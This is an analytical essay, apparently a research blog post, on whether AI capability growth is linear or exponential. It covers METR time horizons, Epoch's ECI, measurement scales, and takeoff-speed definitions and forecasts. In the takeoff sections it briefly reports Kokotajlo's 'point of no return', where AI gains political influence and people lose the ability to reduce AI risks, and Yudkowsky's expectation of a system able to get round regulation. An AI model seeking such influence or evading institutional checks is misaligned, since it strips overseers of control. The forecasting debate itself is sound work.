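METR's trend mostly covers tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The November update also included work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

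AI may be worse at such work and still improve at it just as fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found very different horizons but similar exponential trends. Becker, as a starting point, assumes that writing quality and research judgement also improve at a similar pace from a lower level.

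Naam (2026) disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, which suggests that horizons in real work are growing more slowly than the extrapolation, as well as being shorter. But four months is a short period, and Naam compared real work with an extrapolation, not with METR's measurements.

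Another objection concerns what developers spend to get these results. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a sceptical blog post, suggests that once a model makes few enough errors to benefit from working longer, longer horizons might just reflect longer runs. METR checks that models can generate enough text to finish, so the limit on text matters. The trend would keep the same shape, but it would depend on developers being able to pay for ever longer runs.

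### How long should the trend last?

The blogger Scott Alexander answers the S-curve argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts that every exponential trend ends, but points out that this doesn't tell us when. UN demographers have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. The first AI model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis was far from their curve.

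These examples are all failed predictions, so they cannot show how often predictions of a plateau come true. Another of Alexander's examples fits the two-technology model well. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which reached its limit before a better one replaced it. Then no replacement came, and the record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For anyone who doesn't understand that, he recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, it would continue for about seven more years "on average". Alexander also gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

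The 22% comes from a formula that assumes we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The chance that a trend of age T lasts at least s more years is then T/(T + s). With T = 7 and s = 2, that is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite because the formula gives too much weight to extremely long-lived trends.

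If "on average" refers to the mean, the simplest formula in the same family that gives a mean of seven more years is the square of the earlier fraction, (T/(T + s))². The chance that the trend ends within two years then rises to 40%, and the median falls to 2.9 years. Both versions are consistent with Lindy's Law.

The answer also depends on which trend is meant. Task length doubled every seven months for about five years and then began doubling faster, so a trend can end without a plateau. The faster trend, which began in 2024, was about two years old when Alexander wrote. The formula that gave 22% gives this trend a 50% chance of ending within two more years, but it doesn't indicate whether growth would then slow down or speed up again.

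## Which scale should AI capability be measured on?

No single scale suits every question, and whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends largely on the scale. The ECI's straight line and METR's exponential curve mostly describe the same progress, because ECI scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. The ECI can show whether progress has sped up, but its percentage growth is meaningless, unlike that of GDP per capita, which is meaningful even though it depends on how statisticians measure prices. The AI measures most like GDP are revenue and cost, and both have been changing roughly exponentially.

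### The same models on two scales

The next table combines ECI scores from Epoch AI's September data with time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update that enlarged the test.

| Model | ECI | Time horizon | ECI points above GPT-4 | Horizon as a multiple of GPT-4's | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | – | 1 | 0 |
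| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 60 minutes | 15.6 | 17 | 4.1 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 121 minutes | 20.9 | 35 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 214 minutes | 23.8 | 61 | 5.9 |

For all three later models, each doubling of the horizon goes with about 4 ECI points. If H is the horizon in minutes, then

ECI ≈ 126 + 4·log₂(H/3.5).

When the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the horizon therefore doubles 3.5 times a year, or every 3.4 months. Epoch AI estimated about 5 points per doubling when it launched the index, which would make the doubling time 4.3 months. METR's estimate was 4.3 months in January, and the figure reported in November was 3.6 months. So linear growth in the ECI is consistent with exponential growth in the horizon.

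Ho and colleagues tested the link on more models. They fitted the equation ln(H) = 3.69C − 4.58 to about 60% of the models that had both scores and checked it on the rest. Here H is the horizon and C is capability on their original scale. The equation predicted horizons with an R² of 0.85. In ECI points, it implies about 4.5 points per doubling of the horizon.

The match between ECI scores and METR's time horizons is only approximate. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost identical ECI scores, but METR's January horizons for them were 214 and 320 minutes. METR's figures also vary between versions. The older test gave GPT-5 about 137 minutes, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a mistake in the fitting method affected results until March 3, 2026.

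Nguyen and Fithian found an even closer match within METR's own data. They estimated an ability score for each AI system from its successes and failures on METR's tasks, much as the ECI does with benchmarks. After they shifted and stretched the scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes follows a similar pattern, rising by about 6 percentage points each time the horizon doubles.

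The exponential curve appears when METR converts ability into human working time, because harder tasks take people disproportionately longer. Someone who can correct a spelling mistake on a web page in a minute might need years to write the browser that displays it. If each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, an AI that improves by one step every four months has a horizon that doubles every four months.

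The exponential trend in task length still matters, because employers pay for hours of work. But how long a task takes depends on who does it. METR notes that the people it times know less about a project than the professionals who normally do such work, so its task lengths probably overstate how long those professionals would take.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives the order of things but not the size of the gaps between them. Someone without a thermometer, for example, can rank three baths from coldest to hottest.

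Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68 degrees, a rise of 36%, and in kelvins they are about 283 and 293, a rise of 3.5%. Of these three scales, only kelvin starts at absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale, so percentage changes in it have a physical meaning.

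Calculating a percentage growth rate requires a ratio scale. An interval scale is enough to tell whether the yearly gains are constant or rising, because a straight line stays straight when the zero moves or the units change. An ordinal scale isn't enough for either, because an analyst can turn any record that keeps rising into a straight line or an exponential curve by changing the spacing of the marks on the vertical axis.

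GDP per capita is measured on a ratio scale, and so is the time horizon if it is treated only as a measure of time. Epoch AI intends the ECI to be an interval scale, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but it warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

On the ECI, 14 points is 10.2% of o1-mini's score of 136.6 and 8.6% of Claude Fable 5's 162.5. Both percentages depend on where Epoch AI put the zero, though their decline resembles the falling percentage growth of a European economy. Ho and colleagues originally set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, which corresponds to an ECI of about 87.

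| Position of the zero | 14 points as a share of o1-mini's score | 14 points as a share of Claude Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's current zero | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| WinoGrande's difficulty (ECI of about 87) | 28% | 19% |
| 1,000 points below the current zero | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The models are the same in every row. France's slowdown from nearly 5% growth a year to under 2% doesn't have this problem, because an income of zero means the same in every currency. Gains on the ECI can still be compared with each other. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, more than twice the 6 points a year of earlier models, and that ratio is the same wherever the zero is.

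### The same argument about chess

In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, published in 2018 by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten discussed the Elo ratings of chess programs. Elo ratings measure players' strength from their results, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the points in their games. The best programs' ratings had risen almost linearly for decades, by about 50 points a year, while computer speed and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten concluded that exponential improvement in an AI system's inputs can produce slower improvement in its performance.

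Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. The Elo formula gives them some support. If a player leads by d points, and a draw counts as half a win, then

odds of winning = 10^(d/400).

A gain of 50 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating any fixed opponent by 1.33. At 50 points a year, the odds double about every 2.4 years and grow tenfold in eight. Similarly, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a gain of 14 ECI points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 16.

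Felten accepts that a rating based on these odds, which he calls "ExpElo", would make the same predictions as Elo. He prefers Elo because chess organisations chose it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. But these reasons mainly show that chess players find Elo convenient. A reader replied that players can only be ranked, so the shape of any growth curve is arbitrary.

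Felten said this was arguably right for chess, but that other AI tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. Even with an error rate, progress can be measured in relative or absolute terms. Cutting errors from 2% to 1% halves the number of mistakes but raises accuracy by only one percentage point.

Perfect play sets a limit on both scales. A program that plays perfectly in half of its games against a perfect opponent would score 50% in those games, and so at least 25% overall. That puts it at most about 200 Elo points behind. When the best programs were rated between 3,400 and 3,500, Felten cited an estimate of 3,600 for perfect play and expected progress to level off within a few years.

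Linear growth in Elo can also be very fast. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed* (2026) gives Elo ratings to robot control programs and to the tasks they attempt, such as handling objects. The best program's rating has risen at a pace of about 730 points a year since June 2026. Under the standard Elo formula, a year at that pace would multiply the odds of success at a given task by about 67, raising a 50% chance of success to 98.5%.

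### The case that AI capability has no good y-axis

Some critics doubt that the ECI is even an interval scale. They argue that existing measures of AI capability can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

Part of the problem is the link function, the curve that converts capability into a benchmark score. The ECI uses a logistic curve, on which the step from a score of 99% to 99.9% is half as large as the step from 50% to 99%. On another S-shaped curve that statisticians often use, based on the normal distribution, it is only a third as large. The two curves look very similar, and benchmark data may fit both about equally well, so the sizes of the steps depend partly on which curve the analyst chooses.

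Swapping one curve for another mostly affects the gaps between neighbouring models, not the long-run trend. A more important assumption is that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in difficulty and slope. Without this assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

Designers also aim new benchmarks at current models. If AI progress slowed while designers wrote tests that picked up smaller and smaller differences, scores on each new test would still climb quickly. Analysts could distinguish this from real progress only by relying on the assumption about the shape of the curves.

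Critics suspect that this explains some of the speed-up in 2024. The first reasoning models arrived around the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. METR's test also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the speed-up begins at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster once models reached them. The ECI and the time horizon would then be distorted in the same way, so their agreement would not confirm the speed-up.

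This is possible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The ECI already gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper benchmarks distort the index only if the estimated slopes are wrong. The criticism applies more strongly to METR, which fits one curve per model across both sets of tasks. WeirdML, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up, is a single benchmark that doesn't join two sets of tasks. This is consistent with the criticism, but reinforcement learning may also have helped less on WeirdML's tasks.

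Time horizons have a true zero, but they don't settle which scale to use. On METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, those ten weeks would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of AI. Few people would accept that, so even those who trust METR's measurements need another way to convert time horizons into capability.

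Early thermometers had a similar weakness. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agree at two temperatures can disagree in between. Thermodynamics eventually gave physicists a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability.

### Can a flawed index still be useful?

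An index can be useful without perfectly equal steps if it predicts something people care about. IQ scores have many of the same weaknesses as the ECI, yet they predict school results reasonably well.

The ECI predicts other test results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares models' rankings on pairs of 17 benchmarks and reports a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). This supports combining the benchmarks into a single ranking, but rankings can't show whether each point on the index represents the same gain in capability.

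The results for time horizons are stronger evidence because they also test the size of the gaps. Ho and colleagues' capability scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85. The R² was 0.75 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

Forecasts for new models have been less accurate. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, uses Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes private benchmarks. For existing models, a straight line relating this index to the logarithm of the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99. A similar line for the 80% horizon predicted 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR later measured an early version of that model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The prediction was about 1.8 times the measured value, an error equal to three or four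 months of progress at the pace METR reported in January.

A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers the ECI to time horizons as a measure of general ability because the ECI draws on more varied data. The commenter argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show it.

The ECI predicts time horizons, but those are also test results, and the two measures may share the same faults. The ECI's link to practical results is looser. When time horizons were about one hour, METR found that AI tools slowed software developers down by about 20%. When horizons had grown to about five hours, it found, with many caveats, that the tools sped developers up by a similar amount. The ECI is therefore better evidence that the pace of progress has changed than of how much the change matters.

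### What GDP per capita measures better, and what it doesn't

GDP per capita avoids some of these problems because people buy and sell most of what it counts. Statisticians can use prices to add bread to haircuts, whereas there is no such basis for weighting the benchmarks in an AI index. But calculating real GDP requires a price index to remove inflation, and different indices can give very different growth rates.

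Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves of bread at €1 each and 10 computers at €10 each. Ten years later it still makes 100 loaves at €1, but it makes 40 computers at €2.50. At the old prices, output rose 150%, from €200 to €500. At the new prices, it rose 60%, from €125 to €200. Many statistics offices now update the prices every year and link the yearly growth rates, which usually gives a figure in between.

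Changes in quality make this harder. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as good, statisticians should count that as a fall in price, and they have to judge what "twice as good" means. A completely new product has no earlier price, so GDP mostly misses the benefit of being able to buy it for the first time. GDP also misses most of the value of free services.

Errors of this kind could change the shape of Europe's growth. Suppose official figures had overstated French inflation by half a percentage point every year since 1973. Starting from the 1973 level, GDP per capita would then have risen by about $650 a year in 1973–90 and $740 a year in 1990–2007, instead of about $500 a year in both periods. The straight line would have bent upwards, but it would still have been far from exponential, which would have required increases of about $1,010 a year in the second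 period.

GDP per capita isn't an interval scale for well-being either. An extra $500 a year probably matters more to someone with an income of $10,000 than to someone with $40,000. Like the time horizon, GDP per capita has meaningful units, but equal gains in it may not be equally valuable.

### AI measures with a true zero

The computing power or money needed to reach a fixed level of performance has a true zero. Ho and colleagues estimated how the computing power needed has changed. They first compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, to see how much capability rises with training compute. They then worked out how much newer models had improved beyond what their extra compute would explain. By this estimate, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The uncertainty is very large, with estimates for different groups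 of models ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold fall.

The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tests. A score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

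The falling cost of reaching a given score measures how quickly existing abilities become cheaper. Because the score is held fixed, the cost doesn't measure how quickly the best models improve, and it is undefined for scores that no model can yet reach.

Revenue is closer to GDP because it measures what customers pay. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. But revenue can grow because more people discover a product, even if the product doesn't improve. It can also lag behind capability while businesses learn how to use new models, or when competition forces prices down.

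Turning revenue into a quantity of AI requires a price index, as calculating real GDP does. Suppose AI revenue triples in a year. If statisticians use the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score, which falls 13-fold, the quantity of AI sold rises 39-fold. If they ignore quality, and the newest model costs the same as last year's, the quantity only triples. The larger figure suits customers who need a fixed level of ability and buy more of it as it gets cheaper. For customers who always pay for the best model, the right figure depends on how much better the new model is, so the price index itself requires a measure of capability.

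## How fast would takeoff be if the trend stayed linear?

If output kept rising by the same amount each year, there would be no economic takeoff, because each doubling would take longer than the last. But AI could go from one important threshold to the next in a year or two if its capability kept rising by 14 ECI points a year. How quickly the economy then changed would depend on how much each extra point is worth, and the evidence on that is limited.

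### Definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by capability alone, as the period between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarizes his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days).

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual 3%. The definition depends only on which doubling comes first, so a "slow" takeoff could still be over in a few years. A slow takeoff would also change the world sooner than a fast one, because weaker AI systems would already have large effects.

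A third definition, from Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that employers would profit from the change and could make it within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the work. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion. Davidson calls this starting point fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

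Bostrom's definition of takeoff begins roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after full automation becomes possible, so most of the upheaval could come before Bostrom's starting point.

### The case against using GDP

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks GDP is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, which could take years. Winning political influence might be quicker and might take only one AI system. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction could afford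 it.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, although world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend. One reply was that European growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, while the world's had grown by less than 0.1% a year for most of history. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example.

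Christiano still expects growth to speed up before any point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies can put each system to use before a much better one arrives. The economic benefits of electricity came slowly, which is a reason to doubt this, and economists have found that reorganising around a new technology can even lower output at first.

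Christiano's GDP test is clear and anyone can check it, but its result might come too late to be useful. Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by factors such as whether small AI failures give warning of large ones, how many developers are at the frontier, and how worried people are. These are closer to what matters for safety, but observers could easily disagree about them.

### Linear growth in output

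An economy with a GDP per capita of $40,000, close to that of France, would take 80 years to reach $80,000 if it added $500 a year, and another 160 years to double again. With a constant population, doubling in four years would require adding $10,000 a year, 20 times as much, and doubling in one year would require adding $40,000, 80 times as much.

Constant percentage growth doesn't produce a takeoff either. At 2% a year, every doubling takes 35 years. Christiano's definition requires the growth rate to rise a lot, which can't happen on a linear or exponential trend. So it hardly matters here which of the two fits postwar Europe better. Either trend would have to break before a takeoff could begin, and neither can be used to predict how sharp the break would be.

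Even a large break in the linear trend might not make GDP per capita double in a year. The largest break in Philippon's productivity record, around 1930, raised the yearly gain about ninefold. If the yearly gain in GDP per capita rose that much, from $500 to $4,500, the first doubling would take about nine years and the second about 18. A one-year doubling would need either a much larger break or several breaks in quick succession.

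### Linear growth in capability

Capability thresholds are different because they stay in place. A doubling of GDP gets larger as GDP rises, whereas the gap between two fixed levels of AI ability does not. If the frontier moves in a straight line,

time between thresholds = distance ÷ yearly gain.

At 14 ECI points a year, AI would take 1.4 years to get from one threshold to another 20 points higher, and at 6 points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models, it would take 3.3 years. By Epoch AI's published scores, the frontier gained almost 20 points in the 1.4 years between o1-mini and GPT-5.3 Codex, which was released in February 2026.

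| Distance between thresholds | Time at 6 points a year | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 months | 4 months |
| 20 points | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 points | 8.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 140 points | 23 years | 10 years |

The percentage growth rate falls over time, but this doesn't affect these times, and the rate depends on the index's arbitrary zero. If growth were instead exponential, starting from a score of 150 at the same initial pace, AI would reach 170 only about a month sooner.

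If the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, it would move about 0.04 points a day. Takeoff would then be fast in Bostrom's sense only if human-level AI and superintelligence were a small fraction of a point apart, which is far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A takeoff lasting a decade, which Bostrom would call slow, would need a distance of 140 points, twice the distance between DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Most distances in between would give a moderate takeoff of months or years.

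The distance is the weak point of this arithmetic, because nobody knows where the thresholds are on the ECI. Even the top models of November 2026 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, and human-level performance at that kind of work might require another 10 points or 100.

### What an extra point might be worth

Three invented examples show how much takeoff speed depends on the link between capability and economic value. Suppose that people produce a constant 100 units of output a year, that AI starts by adding 0.1, and that the ECI rises by 14 points a year. The 0.1 is roughly AI's present share. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year, about a thousandth of the world economy.

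The numbers in these three examples are illustrative, not estimates. With a proportional link, each ECI point adds the same amount to the value of AI's output, here 0.1 units. With an exponential link, the value doubles every 5 points, or about every four months. With a threshold, the value stays at 0.1 units until the ECI has risen by 40 points and then jumps to 300.

| Years from now | ECI points gained | Total output: proportional link | Total output: exponential link | Total output: threshold |
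|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 14 | 101.5 | 100.7 | 100.1 |
| 2 | 28 | 102.9 | 104.9 | 100.1 |
| 3 | 42 | 104.3 | 133.8 | 400.0 |
| 4 | 56 | 105.7 | 335.3 | 400.0 |
| 5 | 70 | 107.1 | 1,738.4 | 400.0 |

The same linear growth in capability leads to very different economic growth under the three links between capability and output. With the proportional link, AI adds 1.4 units a year, and output takes about 70 years to double. With the exponential link, AI's effect is barely noticeable for two years, and then output multiplies by 2.5 in the fourth. With the threshold, AI has no effect until output quadruples in a single step.

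The exponential case resembles the argument of the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. If AI grows much faster than the rest of the economy but starts from almost nothing, it has little effect on GDP until shortly before it dominates. The economic change can therefore be abrupt even if technological progress is gradual.

A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, puts the boundary between slow and fast takeoff at roughly a tripling of AI's output each year. Suppose AI's output grows at that rate and adds to human output. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI's growth from about 1% to 100% of human output nearly doubled the total, and ordinary growth in human output would have supplied the rest. Takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's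 definition if AI's output grows more slowly than this, and fast if it grows faster.

In the exponential example, AI's output grows sevenfold a year if ECI rises by 14 points a year, so takeoff is fast. With the same link between ECI and output, a rise of 6 points a year makes output grow only 2.3-fold a year, and takeoff is slow. Linear growth in ECI can therefore lead to either a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on its slope.

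In his reply, Christiano also gives a reason to expect a slower takeoff. People and AI systems often produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so weaker AI should raise output earlier than adding their separate outputs would suggest. Another participant in the discussion thinks this effect is too small to matter. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own definition at 40–50%, up from 30% when he proposed the definition, with most of that probability in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow.

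### Evidence on the link

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asserts in *Three Observations* that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is "super-exponential". Value would then grow even faster than in the exponential example. Altman infers that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. This conclusion serves OpenAI's interests, since the company is raising money on this scale.

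Christiano's guess that revenue from AI was growing two- to fourfold a year offers a rough check. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, revenue doubles every 7 to 14 points. By Christiano's definition, takeoff would be fast if revenue doubled every 7 points and slow if it doubled every 14.

But revenue also reflects adoption, and Epoch AI points out that it matters whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption. If it does, further progress should keep bringing in new revenue. If the past four years were mostly one long wave, revenue growth could fade even as the ECI kept rising, and each point would be worth less than the revenue figures suggest.

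One argument for a smooth link between AI performance and economic impact is that developers try to make AI useful at every stage. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that a technology with 95% of the necessary parts can have almost none of the impact. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but have not come a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expects regulation and slow institutions to hold back weaker AI until a system arrives that can get round them, so GDP might stay on its old trend until then.

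Christiano responds that evolution did not select chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas companies do select AI systems for it. This is a fair reason to doubt the chimpanzee analogy. AI companies also already earn large sums from imperfect systems, which we wouldn't expect if AI had to pass a strict threshold before being useful. There could still be a later threshold, since some work may be worth little until AI can do all of it without supervision.

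### Davidson's estimate of about three years

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also divides a distance by a speed, but it measures both in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. His best guess is that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them.

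Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for this distance is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he thought two more jumps of that size would be about enough, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two orders of magnitude. If the remaining tasks require training on work that lasts for months, the distance could be more than five. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible.

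Effective compute grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending on the largest training runs. Davidson expects that, without any help from AI, it would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, which gives a takeoff of eight years. More detailed versions of the model give other answers.

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple model, human investment only | 8 years |
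| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

The first two rows are the closest to a linear trend. The model ties the share of tasks that AI can do to orders of magnitude of effective compute, so the share rises in a straight line if compute grows by a constant number of orders of magnitude a year. Letting AI speed up AI research and the wider economy bends the line upwards and shortens takeoff from 12 years to five. The median of three years is lower still, partly because research might be easier to automate than other work.

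The range around that median is wide. In the simulations, takeoff had a 10% chance of taking less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 12.5 years. Davidson's own estimates, which adjust for things the model omits, have the same median but run from 0.3 to 20 years.

Davidson's model of automation also provides a more principled link between AI and output than the invented ones above. If AI does a share x of all tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least

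1/(1 − x).

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25, automating 50% doubles it, and automating 75% quadruples it. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would cube these factors, so automating half of all tasks could multiply output by up to eight.

If the automated share x rises by the same amount each year, 1/(1 − x) follows a hyperbolic curve, so linear progress in automation would produce faster-than-exponential growth. The formula becomes infinite at full automation, but real output would stay finite because production also needs machines and buildings. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold.

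This formula also connects Davidson's definition to Christiano's. Two years before full automation, people do twice the share of tasks that they will do a year later, so output doubles over that year, the first one-year doubling. Output has doubled before that year begins only if half of the tasks are already automated, so automating everything at a steady pace must take at least four years. Going from 20% to 100% would take 80% of that time, or 3.2 years. Davidson's median of about three years is therefore very close to the line between a slow and a fast takeoff, at least in this simplified version with no delay in using AI.

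Several of Davidson's assumptions could shift the estimate. Davidson assumes that 2020 methods could have produced human-level AI with enough computing power, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. The model leaves out sudden leaps from new kinds of algorithms, which could shorten takeoff. It also leaves out shortages of training data and delays in deploying AI, which could lengthen takeoff. And it treats the economy as a fixed list of tasks, although people will invent new ones.

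### Does a century of steady growth make explosive growth unlikely?

The most obvious argument against these scenarios is that nothing like them has happened in a modern economy. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson examines the chance that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. GDP per capita in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. In a survey he cites, every expert was 90% confident that growth in GDP per capita would average less than 5% a year until 2100.

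If growth has been linear, this argument becomes somewhat stronger, because continuing the trend means ever lower percentage growth. Davidson also expects growth to slow unless AI speeds it up, but for different reasons. Ideas are getting harder to find, and the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows.

Davidson replies that the steady period is a small part of history. World output grew by about 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. Someone in 1750 who ruled out growth far above anything yet seen would have been wrong. The survey is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts saw growth figures for the twentieth century but were told nothing about the longer record or about AI, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

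Davidson also proposes a reason why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. AI that could replace human workers would restore it, since companies could use extra output to build more AI systems. By his calculations, the loop would then be strong enough to overcome the steeply diminishing returns to research implied by American productivity data (a φ of about −2).

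The history behind this reply is uncertain. Estimates of output before 1500 are too poor to rule out that growth was roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600, then rose gradually to a higher rate around the Industrial Revolution. Philippon's straight lines with breaks fit that picture better than a smooth acceleration does. A record of occasional jumps would still show that growth can rise far beyond its previous range, but it would be much weaker evidence that a feedback loop caused the rise.

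A better objection is that a century of automation has not raised growth. Davidson explains this by comparing the economy to making cheese sandwiches. If machines make the bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, that person's speed limits output. Similarly, farming became so productive that it shrank to a small share of GDP, and growth came to depend on the rest of the economy. The century of steady growth is therefore good evidence that partial automation need not cause a takeoff, but it is weak evidence about full automation, which has never happened. Davidson accepts that a few essential tasks might be hard to automate, and that regulation or slow physical experiments could also hold growth back.

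He gives a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. The combined chance is more than 10%, though an appendix to the same report puts it at about 30%.

The other objection Davidson took seriously in 2021 was that no important part of the economy was growing at anything like 30% a year. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests on American data up to 2014, looking for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. Five showed no signs, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. AI revenue has since grown far faster than 30% a year, but the industry is still too small to affect such tests much. If sales equal to a thousandth of the world economy tripled in a year, they would add only 0.2% to world output. After four years of tripling, they would equal about 8% of today's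 output, and a fifth tripling would add another 16%.

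## What could bend the AI trend upward or downward?

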